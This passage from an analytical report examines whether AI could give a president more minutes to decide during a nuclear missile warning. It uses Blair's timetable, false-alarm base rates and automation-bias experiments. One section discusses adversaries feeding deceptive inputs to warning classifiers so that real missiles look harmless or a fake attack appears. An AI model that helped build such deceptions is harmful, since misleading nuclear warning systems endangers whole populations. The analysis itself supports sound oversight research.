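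The formula is also weakest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, considers an accidental nuclear war most likely after a mistaken warning during an international crisis. Blair, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

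In a conventional war, some of the missiles on the screen may be real. Staff would then have to work out what the missiles are carrying and where they are going, and finding a computer error would not answer either question. The estimates above don't cover this case. They also don't count the value of using extra time to choose a better response to a real attack. Winnefeld writes that a president would want to know, among other things, the attacker's intentions, the likely civilian deaths, the fallout over neighbouring countries and the effect on allies. Some of that might take hours to learn.

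A long false alarm can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. While staff check a warning, the military may start bomber engines or launch command planes, as it did in 1979 and 1980. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how the other side could detect these steps and raise its own readiness. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether this could happen. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

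## Which steps could AI speed up, and by how many minutes?

In a large missile attack, AI might give the president about two more minutes to decide than the seven in Blair's timetable. If computers did all the data handling instantly, the president would have 12 minutes, but ordinary software could provide two of the five extra minutes. These figures are calculated from Blair's estimates, not measured in a trial. AI could save much more time if the president had hours or days to respond, because staff might then have to draw up new plans rather than offer existing ones.

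### What officials have claimed

General Cotton argued at a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). STRATCOM's published text of the speech, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), does not contain that phrase but has "faster and better decisions". Cotton said STRATCOM was developing "human-led" decision support tools for complex situations in which time is short. He also called for research into the risks, including the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions.

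A month later, he gave a more concrete example at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, 2024). Cotton said that if a president asked for something new, he would rather come back with options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". He also wanted AI to help process intelligence and track the state of his forces. Saltini and colleagues note that STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress was its first with a section on AI and NC3, and that Cotton called AI "central" to modernising the network in that statement.

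TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports what Air Force and Space Force officers said on a panel that year. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning chief at the command that runs the bombers and silo missiles, said speed was "probably the most critical thing". He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force talked about using AI to predict maintenance problems and spot cyber threats. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always make the decision to use a weapon.

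Admiral Correll continued the argument in an August 2026 speech, covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He also wanted tools to model missions quickly, but conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

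Only some of this concerns the time a president would have to decide during a missile attack. Cotton's example is about planning, and the early signs Correll mentioned would come before any launch. Correll has also talked about turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. That is an advantage over an adversary, which would not necessarily give the leader more time to think.

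Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made the argument about missile attacks more directly in a debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. She said that every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves one minute less for the decision, so the government should use software if it can recognise patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths any faster. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, who once led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, replied that AI would be too unreliable in a nuclear crisis. His objection is about accuracy and doesn't rebut her point about time.

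### What exists and what is planned

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes AI as already in use in some components of NC3. According to the Federation, the rule-based AI now in service combines data from several command centres for tactical early warning, meaning warning of an attack that has already begun. Blair's three-minute assessment therefore presumably already includes some help from AI.

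Saltini and colleagues report that OpenAI gave cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories access to its newer reasoning models, to test them on advanced research tasks that included nuclear scenarios. Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency to evaluate what its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could do in the nuclear field and what risks it posed. Saltini and colleagues think such projects make it "highly likely" that advanced AI is being integrated into NC3. The projects are fairly weak evidence of that, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads, while the armed forces run the warning system. Neither project tested whether AI can shorten a response to incoming missiles.

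The plan closest to the missile-warning problem is at an earlier stage. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to propose software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), says that this information is scattered and that existing tools have trouble telling apart objects that are close together. The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Each alert would include a confidence score, and users could see the reasoning behind it and where the data came from.

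The project covers space and missile threats in general, so its use in nuclear warning is only a possibility. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) also mentions two commercial partnerships on air and missile defence, one between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian and the other between BAE and Scale AI. Missile-defence crews sort similar sensor data, but they use it to shoot missiles down, not to advise a president on retaliation.

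The Pentagon does not appear to be hurrying either. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026), a defence website, that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll still counts AI as part of the nuclear modernisation effort. Both accounts can be true, because the head of STRATCOM may want AI in the nuclear network while the rest of the Pentagon puts other uses first. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also thought much of the network was too old to run AI yet, so any minutes AI could save are mostly in the future.

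### Which steps could go faster?

The table lists each step in Blair's timetable, the length he gives for it, and an estimate of how much time AI could remove. These estimates are inferences from what each step involves.

| Step | Length | What AI could do | Most it could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | 1 minute | Almost nothing | None |
| Assessment by warning crews | 3 minutes | Combine and classify the data | 2 minutes, or 3 if people did no checking |
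| Assembling the conference | 5 minutes | Very little | None |
| Briefing | 1 minute | Draft a summary and display the threat | A few seconds |
| Stating the choice and proving identity | 1 minute | Nothing without weakening a safeguard | None |
| Formatting and sending the order | 2 minutes | Fill in and send the message, which ordinary software could also do | 2 minutes |
| Crew checks and launch | 7 minutes | Nothing | None |

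AI has the most to offer in the assessment step. A machine-learning tool could compare the heat signatures in the satellite data with those of earlier launches, separate missiles that are close together, project their paths and check the result against intelligence reports. Saltini and colleagues expect this kind of tool to confirm threats sooner and produce fewer false positives. It might also distinguish real warheads from decoys, which would give the president a better idea of the size of the attack.

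How much time this would save is uncertain. Blair's three minutes is a limit on how long crews may take, so it doesn't show how much of that time computers use and how much people use. If computers already finish in a few seconds, crews would have to decide faster to save two minutes. If the software meets the Defense Innovation Unit's five-second requirement and the whole assessment takes a minute, crews have 55 seconds to check the result and report how confident they are.

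Officials say they want to keep that check. Neuman told the 2025 panel that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that a human has to stay in the loop because corrupted data might otherwise go unnoticed. A clear display of the evidence could help people check faster, but they would still need some time.

Mineiro also argued that computers are better than people at handling "petabytes of data". That is a stronger argument for AI in intelligence work than in the first minutes of a missile attack. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that can handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and about five gigabytes a minute in bursts. Even if a burst lasted the missiles' whole half-hour flight, the software would receive about 150 gigabytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. Other systems may handle more, but deciding whether to believe the data is probably a bigger problem in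 those minutes than the amount of it.

**Conference.** AI can't make a defense secretary answer the phone. Ordinary software could call everyone at once, and deciding whom to wait for is a matter of procedure. Once people have joined, a shared display might reduce the number of questions they need to ask.

**Briefing.** AI could draft the STRATCOM commander's summary while the conference assembled, so that it was ready when the president joined. But someone would still have to say it aloud, and the president would still have to take it in. If the briefing were cut from one minute to 30 seconds, he might spend the 30 seconds saved asking about what it left out.

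**Options.** Using AI for planning, as in Cotton's example, would save almost no time in a large attack, because STRATCOM has already prepared the plans. AI could still make those plans more useful. Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive targeting", in which software updates the targets and their order of priority as new data arrive. It could, for example, remove a missile base from the list if its missiles had already left. But the president could end up with more choices than anyone can explain in a minute. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop counted planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses of AI.

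In the transmission step, software that inserts the president's choice into a template could do most of the work of formatting and sending the order almost instantly. The inputs and format are fixed, so a program that learns from data would bring no benefit and would add new ways to fail.

Neuman's more ambitious idea, choosing the best path for the order, would probably save little time when the network is intact, because electronic messages travel quickly whichever way they go. If nuclear explosions or jamming had damaged the network, a person might not know which links still worked, and software that could identify them could prevent a long delay or a lost order. That would help meet the requirement that an order always gets through, but it would not give the president a predictable number of extra minutes.

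### Seven minutes, nine or 12

In Blair's timetable, the briefing ends at minute 10 and the president has to decide by minute 17. If assessment takes one minute instead of three, the briefing ends at minute 8 and he has nine minutes to decide instead of seven.

If assessment and order formatting both took no time, the briefing would end at minute seven. The order would also take two minutes less to reach the crews, so the president could wait until minute 19 to decide. That would give him 12 minutes, which is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody checks the assessment. A president willing to lose some of the silo missiles could already have about as long without new technology.

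The saved minutes also differ in when they come, which a total doesn't show. Faster assessment of the satellite data brings the president in sooner, but radar confirmation still arrives between minutes 10 and 15, so all the time saved comes before that confirmation.

If staff wait for radar before they brief the president, as the account by Chambers and colleagues may imply, a quicker satellite assessment saves no time. This table again uses Blair's timings to compare the two accounts.

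| Change | Window if the president is briefed before radar confirms | Part of that window after radar confirms | Window if staff wait for radar before briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | 2–7 minutes | 1–6 minutes |
| Assessment takes 1 minute, not 3 | 9 minutes | 2–7 minutes | 1–6 minutes |
| Order formatting takes no time | 9 minutes | 4–9 minutes | 3–8 minutes |
| Assessment and formatting both take no time | 12 minutes | 4–9 minutes | 3–8 minutes |

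Faster assessment and faster formatting each add two minutes, producing a nine-minute window, but only faster formatting gives the president longer to consider an attack after two kinds of sensor have confirmed it. The two minutes from formatting are therefore more dependable, and saving them does not require AI. AI might also save some time after the radar detects the missiles, by calculating their targets sooner. Blair's range of minutes ten to 15 covers both that calculation and the wait for the missiles to come into view, so it does not show how much time AI could save there.

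### What earlier notice is good for

If the attack is real, the president can use two minutes of early notice, even without radar confirmation, to ask about the options, bring in another adviser or start moving to safety.

Early notice is less useful if the alarm is false. Staff start looking for an error when the satellite data arrive at minute one, and they have until minute 17 to find it. They still have 16 minutes if the president joins two minutes sooner, but they have 18 if the order takes two minutes less to send.

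If staff need ten minutes on average to resolve an alarm, Barrett and colleagues' formula implies that 20% of alarms are still unresolved after 16 minutes and 17% after 18. If AI helped staff find errors twice as fast, cutting the average to five minutes, only 4% would be unresolved after 16 minutes. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a tool that finds errors sooner would be much more useful than one that only reports sooner. Whether AI can do that depends on how accurate it is with new kinds of alarm.

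A tool that only reported sooner could make things worse, because more false alarms would still be unresolved when the president joined. In Blair's timetable, he joins eight minutes after the satellites detect the missiles. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, the figure Barrett and colleagues give, about 10% would still be unresolved at that point. If he joined after six minutes, it would be 18%. The real shares would be lower, since staff call the president only if they have at least medium confidence in the warning. But if he joined earlier, some alarms that staff now settle without him would reach him.

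### Shorter flights gain the most

Saving two minutes matters more when a missile comes from a submarine near the coast. If the missile takes 15 minutes to reach Washington, Blair's timings leave the president about two minutes to decide. A one-minute assessment would raise that to four minutes, and the ceiling case would raise it to seven.

With a ten-minute flight, a one-minute assessment would end the briefing at minute eight. The president would have to decide by minute seven for the order to get out, so he would still have no time to decide. Only the ceiling case would give him time, and just two minutes of it. AI is therefore most valuable for flights that are short, but not so short that the conference and the briefing use up all the time.

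### When there are hours or days

Cotton's promise to turn hours into minutes makes more sense in a regional war. The president might reject all the prepared plans and ask for a different target or a conventional response. Planners would then have to find out which forces are available, choose weapons and routes, and estimate the damage and casualties. AI could search the intelligence, track the forces and draft several plans at once.

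Suppose planners need two hours to prepare options, and the president and his advisers then discuss them for an hour. In 12 hours they could go through four rounds. If AI and the people checking its work could prepare the options in ten minutes, they could go through ten rounds, or finish four in less than five hours and have the other seven to think. Either gain is far bigger than any possible in a missile attack.

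The illustration assumes that planning takes the most time, which might not be true. Talking to allies, moving bombers and waiting for new satellite images also take time. Lawyers and commanders would also want to review a plan that nobody had studied before the crisis. Cotton's two figures came from an offhand remark about what he would like to be able to tell a president, so they aren't evidence that AI can do the work that quickly.

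Correll's idea would instead add time by giving warning before the launch. If AI noticed preparations for an attack a day ahead, officials could stay near their phones and the president could move somewhere safer. The missiles' flight time would be the same, but the conference might take less than five minutes to assemble. However, if the AI were wrong about the preparations, a later false alarm could be more convincing, especially if warning staff still count intelligence about the enemy's intentions as evidence, as Blair said NORAD did.

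### Does conventional war show that it works?

Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Military Times describes growing demand for AI in air defence, because crews in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Iran have to decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors against many missiles and drones.

Some of this work closely resembles what STRATCOM's planners would do in a regional nuclear crisis. Both involve searching through intelligence, matching weapons to targets and revising plans as the situation changes. The use of AI in Iran makes it more believable that AI could help with such planning and that commanders would accept its help.

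Conventional targeting is a much weaker comparison for a missile attack on the United States. In a conventional campaign, staff handle many targets, so a tool that saves a few minutes on each one saves a great deal of time overall. They can set a doubtful target aside and come back to it, and they often learn afterwards whether they were right. With a nuclear warning, they have one urgent case and no earlier attacks to learn from. The president also needs few new plans, and most of the remaining delay comes from flight times, phone calls and safeguards. Commanders who hit more targets in a day of a conventional campaign have processed them faster, but they may have spent less time thinking about each one.

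Air defence crews, like missile warning crews, have to identify fast-moving objects from unclear sensor data. An air defence crew that misidentifies a drone may waste an interceptor or let the drone through. Those mistakes can kill people, but the harm is limited, and the military can use them to improve the software before the next attack.

### How could anyone test the claim?

Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 found no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should go in NC3. They also knew of no process for comparing AI with other changes, including changes of doctrine, that might achieve as much or more. They pointed out that a government can create decision time in several ways, some of which may be less risky than AI.

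The Federation recommended that the government make such a comparison before it adopts AI, and named changes of doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technical upgrades as alternatives. Automatic formatting of the launch order is one such upgrade, and on Blair's figures it saves as much time as a large improvement in assessment.

A good test would need to measure the president's decision time as well as the software's speed. Exercise staff could give the same simulated warnings to teams with the AI tool, teams with a simpler change, and teams with neither. They could record when the person playing the president joined the call, how much time he had before and after radar confirmation, and how much of it he used. Some of the warnings would have to be false, so that a team couldn't score well by quickly treating every warning as real.

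The workshop's conclusions about risk also affect which uses to test first. Participants worried more about AI supporting rapid decisions that people cannot check than about AI used without time pressure, when people can check the results. Planning over several hours can meet the safer conditions, and AI could also save the most time there. Using AI to cut a three-minute assessment to one minute is closer to the riskier case. Participants also thought people outside government could do much of the conceptual work on decision time without access to classified information.

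## Does AI support help a leader judge a warning correctly?

AI could probably help warning staff recognise some false alarms, such as those caused by a faulty sensor or a misread radar track. It is less likely to help with a warning unlike anything in its training data, which is the kind most likely to reach the president. Experiments suggest that military training may help people resist bad advice from a machine, but the subjects were mostly judging aircraft or medical images, not deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

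### What AI could catch

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that combining sensor data and comparing a launch with known heat signatures could make warnings more accurate as well as faster. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile, so that crews would see fewer false tracks.

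AI could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. A simple rule could have caught the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when screens showed missiles that the sensors had not detected. Machine learning would be more useful for subtler faults, such as sensor readings that slowly drift from normal.

People have weaknesses that software doesn't. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) points out that watching for missiles is tiring and boring, and that tired analysts make mistakes. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought AI could offset human bias by giving leaders a more balanced analysis.

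It is hard to say how far crews should trust a machine, because past military accidents suggest they can trust it too little or too much. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). In 2003 an automated system for telling friend from foe contributed to two accidents with US Patriot missiles, which killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames the usual practice of relying on the automatic settings.

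### One real attack in 10,000 warnings

Even a very accurate program can be wrong most of the time when it reports an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one warning event in 10,000 is a real attack. Suppose also that a classifier, a program that sorts attacks from harmless events, catches 99.9% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real attack it caught.

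Out of ten million events, 1,000 would be attacks, and the classifier would flag 999 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 9,999,000 harmless events. So:

chance that a flagged event is real = 999 / (999 + 9,999) = about 9%

An officer who knew only that the program was "99.9% accurate" might think an attack was almost certain, when the odds were about ten to one against it.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all warning events that are real attacks.

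| Share of events that are real attacks | Chance that a flagged event is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Nobody knows the true base rate, meaning the share of warning events that are real attacks. The United States held 255 missile display conferences in its busiest year between 1977 and 1983. At that pace, one real attack in 10,000 events would mean an attack about every 39 years, which may be too often for peacetime. The base rate could be far higher in a severe crisis, so the same flag might mean a 9% chance of attack in a calm month and a 91% chance during a war scare.

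Someone therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the sensor data, as Stanislav Petrov did during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), Petrov doubted the alarm because five missiles seemed too few for a real American attack and because he knew the warning system was new.

AI might also take over some of this judgement. Rautenbach describes possible tools that would search troop movements, supply lines and communications for signs of a coming nuclear attack. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the early 1980s, when it had about 300 operatives track 292 indicators and fed the results into a primitive computer. If an AI forecast wrongly led staff to put the base rate at one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, they would think a warning had a 91% chance of being real when the actual chance was 9%.

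Experts at workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute doubted that any state would attack first because of a forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for evidence from warning sensors. Rautenbach is less confident that leaders would wait in a crisis.

The example also suggests that developers should try to reduce false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless events instead of 0.1%, the chance that a flagged event was real would rise from 9% to 50%. If it caught every attack instead of 99.9% of them, that chance would hardly change. So software that removes false missile tracks could make warnings much more credible, provided it doesn't also remove the tracks of real missiles.

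### A second sensor or a second model?

Now suppose a second, equally accurate sensor checks every event the classifier flags, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. It would confirm 998 of the 999 real attacks but only ten of the 9,999 false alarms, so 99% of the events flagged by both would be real.

Even if the second sensor caught only 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless events, its agreement with the first would raise the chance of a real attack from 9% to 47%. This is why warning staff look for confirmation from a radar after a satellite reports a launch. But staff who insist on agreement will miss any attack that either sensor misses.

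A second AI model trained on the same data as the first is a poorer check. If the first model mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch, the second may well make the same mistake. In the next table, the second model is assumed to catch 99.9% of attacks, like the first, and the rate at which it repeats the first model's false alarms varies.

| Second check | False alarms it repeats | Chance of a real attack if both agree |
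|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9% |
| Model with nearly the same weaknesses | 90% | 10% |
| Model with some of the same weaknesses | 50% | 17% |
| Model with few of the same weaknesses | 10% | 50% |
| Independent sensor | 0.1% | 99% |

Staff who saw two models agree might feel much surer of the warning, although the agreement adds only one percentage point in the second row.

Combining data can cause the same problem. If a program merges satellite and radar readings into one score without also showing each reading separately, staff can't see whether the two sensors agreed, and they lose the check that the two-sensor rule provides.

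Independent sensors can't catch every kind of mistake either. When Norway launched a scientific rocket in 1995, a satellite and a radar could both have correctly detected it without showing what it was for. Agahi similarly argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may not understand the political and military context well enough to tell whether a launch is a threat.

### Training without examples

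Nobody could show that a real classifier catches 99.9% of nuclear attacks. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need to see it catch about 3,000 attacks without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000. Engineers have no real attacks to use. They can simulate thousands, but that tests the classifier only on attacks that someone has thought of.

The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because satellites detect many harmless rocket launches. But these mostly happen in peacetime. Messmer warns that data from a crisis may look different, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. In a conventional war, for example, the sensors might detect many more missiles, explosions and fires than the training data included, so the false-alarm rate could rise when a mistake would be most dangerous.

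An adversary could also try to fool the program. Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that developers have found it very hard to make AI systems resist inputs designed to mislead them. A nuclear rival could try to make real missiles look harmless. It would have little reason to fake its own attack, since that might provoke a real response, but a third party that wanted a war might fake one. The 0.1% false-alarm rate would then be a poor guide to the program's reliability, because someone would be choosing events that it gets wrong. A trick that worked on one model might also work on a second model trained on the same data.

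In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Air Force lieutenant general Shanahan worries more about deception outside the warning sensors. He expects adversaries to use fake recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort the intelligence that staff use to judge a warning. He also fears that a mistake in one AI system could spread to others that rely on its output.

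These problems matter more because it is hard for staff to see why a machine-learning program has reached its answer. Messmer warns that operators might not have the time or information to challenge a wrong answer. Shanahan adds that leaders might not know AI had helped produce an assessment, because it could have come from an intelligence system outside NC3. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

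### How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI or a human analyst and decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

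People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers to follow its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

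Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also gone to university. In the easier rounds, cadets changed a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between participants, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

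Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Some people counted as rejecting good advice may therefore have already agreed with it.

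The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. Trusting a better-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A commander who relied on a similar assurance about a warning system would need to know whether the tests had resembled a nuclear crisis.

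These results apply more to warning crews than to presidents. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task partly because fairly junior military personnel, not White House officials, do this kind of work. The cadets averaged about 23 years old, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets also did better than the civilians in the practice rounds, although the researchers adjusted for that.

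The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine has raised no alarm, which in missile warning would mean missing an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Crews who had watched a warning tool perform well for years might therefore be the least inclined to check it, and more likely to miss an attack it failed to detect.

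### Does time pressure make people trust AI more?

The evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 people moved towards an AI's advice in a pathology task, on a scale where 0 normally means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The increase is small but would be unlikely to appear by chance.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. It also describes one in which people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, and were about as accurate.

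Showing warning crews the AI's answer first could save time but make the human check less independent. Crews who form their own view first have something to compare with the AI's answer, which may help them notice a mistake.

More time may not help a leader catch the AI's mistakes. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The paper reports the extra deference only as a trend, so the evidence for it is fairly weak. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a president with two more minutes would use them to question the AI.

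### What does it cost to check the answer?

On Blair's figures, AI could give the president about two more minutes by cutting the warning crews' assessment from three minutes to one. If the crews then spent two minutes checking the AI's answer, the gain would disappear. If they left the checking to the president, he might ask why the program classified the attack as real and whether radar data confirmed it. If each question took a minute to pass on and answer, that would also use up the two minutes.

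This might still be a good use of the time. The president would have the same seven minutes as before to think about his response, but he would have a better idea of whether the attack was real. Officials could not then claim that AI had given him nine minutes to think.

An AI's explanation won't always make checking easier. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some people saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw a language model's explanation of it. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction were particularly good at relying on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

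People who saw the most persuasive explanations also took much longer to respond. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, so the full delay was even longer. The participants were not making nuclear decisions, but the result matters for the Defense Innovation Unit's plan to show users the reasoning behind each missile alert. An exercise would have to show that this display helps crews catch errors, and measure how long they need to read it.

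AI that points staff to a specific fault may be more useful than AI that gives them an overall verdict, because a specific fault is easier to check. If a program reports that a particular radar has probably failed, an officer can call the site and ask, but nobody can verify an 87% chance of attack in two minutes.

### From warning crews to the president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt used *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear crisis, to study the president's decision. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Participants played a president with about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch the silo missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them.

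Advisers in the simulation offered three options for retaliation. Kütt said in a Guardian report, reposted by ISPR as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people "picked an escalatory option" and very few decided not to respond. Weiner and Kütt's summary, published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, describes one experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. They have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and participant interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025).

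The participants faced a choice much closer to a president's than the cadets did, but they were not heads of government and knew that no missiles were coming. The published descriptions also don't mention AI advice, so the study is evidence about how people choose under nuclear pressure, not about whether AI would help them.

Singer thinks presidents are unlikely to trust AI too much, because political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were divided on this. Some expected national leaders, who tend to be older, to be wary of AI, while others said leaders are often more accepting of it than their subordinates.

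Singer may be right about a president who knows that the advice comes from a machine. But even a president who rejected every AI recommendation could still depend on AI if warning crews had used it to decide that they had high confidence in an attack. When the STRATCOM commander briefed him, he might hear only the crews' conclusion.

The list of options can also influence the choice. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes surveys of the American public by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues. Some people chose between no strike and a nuclear weapon that would kill a given number of Iranian civilians. Others chose among no strike, a weapon that would kill 100,000 and one that would kill two million. More people chose the 100,000 option when they could compare it with the deadlier one, including people who would otherwise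 not have struck. The study was still under peer review when the article appeared in August 2025.

Weiner ran a related survey experiment in which some people saw only strike options and others also saw an option not to launch. More people decided against launching when that option was listed. Those who changed their choice had tended to favour the strike with the fewest casualties. An AI tool that drafted three accurate strike options in seconds but left out the option to wait could therefore make a launch more likely.

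## Do faster decisions make a crisis more stable?

Faster decisions make a crisis more stable only if the leader keeps the minutes saved. If a rival speeds up too, and each side plans around the other's speed, both can end up with no more time than before. Nobody has tested the whole argument in an experiment. The closest evidence comes from surveys about automated nuclear threats and from simulated crises in which language models choose the moves.

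### The argument for speed

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first or fears that waiting will cost it its forces. A leader who expects to lose his missiles before he can use them has a reason to strike early, or to launch on weak evidence. The argument for AI is that faster assessment and transmission would let him wait for better evidence and still get an order out in time. An adversary who knew this would have nothing to gain from a surprise attack, because it couldn't prevent retaliation. If both countries were in that position, neither would have to fear the other striking first.

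Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accept part of this argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They think automation could process information quickly, carry orders faithfully and buy leaders more time in a crisis. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

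By Schelling's test, speed matters only if a country needs it to retaliate. American submarines at sea can retaliate even after the United States has absorbed an attack, so two more minutes to decide whether to launch the silo missiles would change an attacker's calculation only slightly. The case for faster decisions is stronger for a country that keeps most of its weapons at known sites, or whose leader fears that an attack will kill him before he can give an order.

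Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to accept riskier automation when they fear for their ability to retaliate. The governments with the most to gain from speed may therefore be the most willing to remove human checks to get it.

The adversary also has to believe that the faster system works. A government can't easily prove how well its warning software works without helping an adversary find the weaknesses. An adversary who is convinced might attack the network first. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could hack their opponent's nuclear command network. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack, but those percentages alone don't show how many would have attacked without it.

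### Letting a machine retaliate

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make an extreme case for faster decisions in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They note that Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, while a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch.

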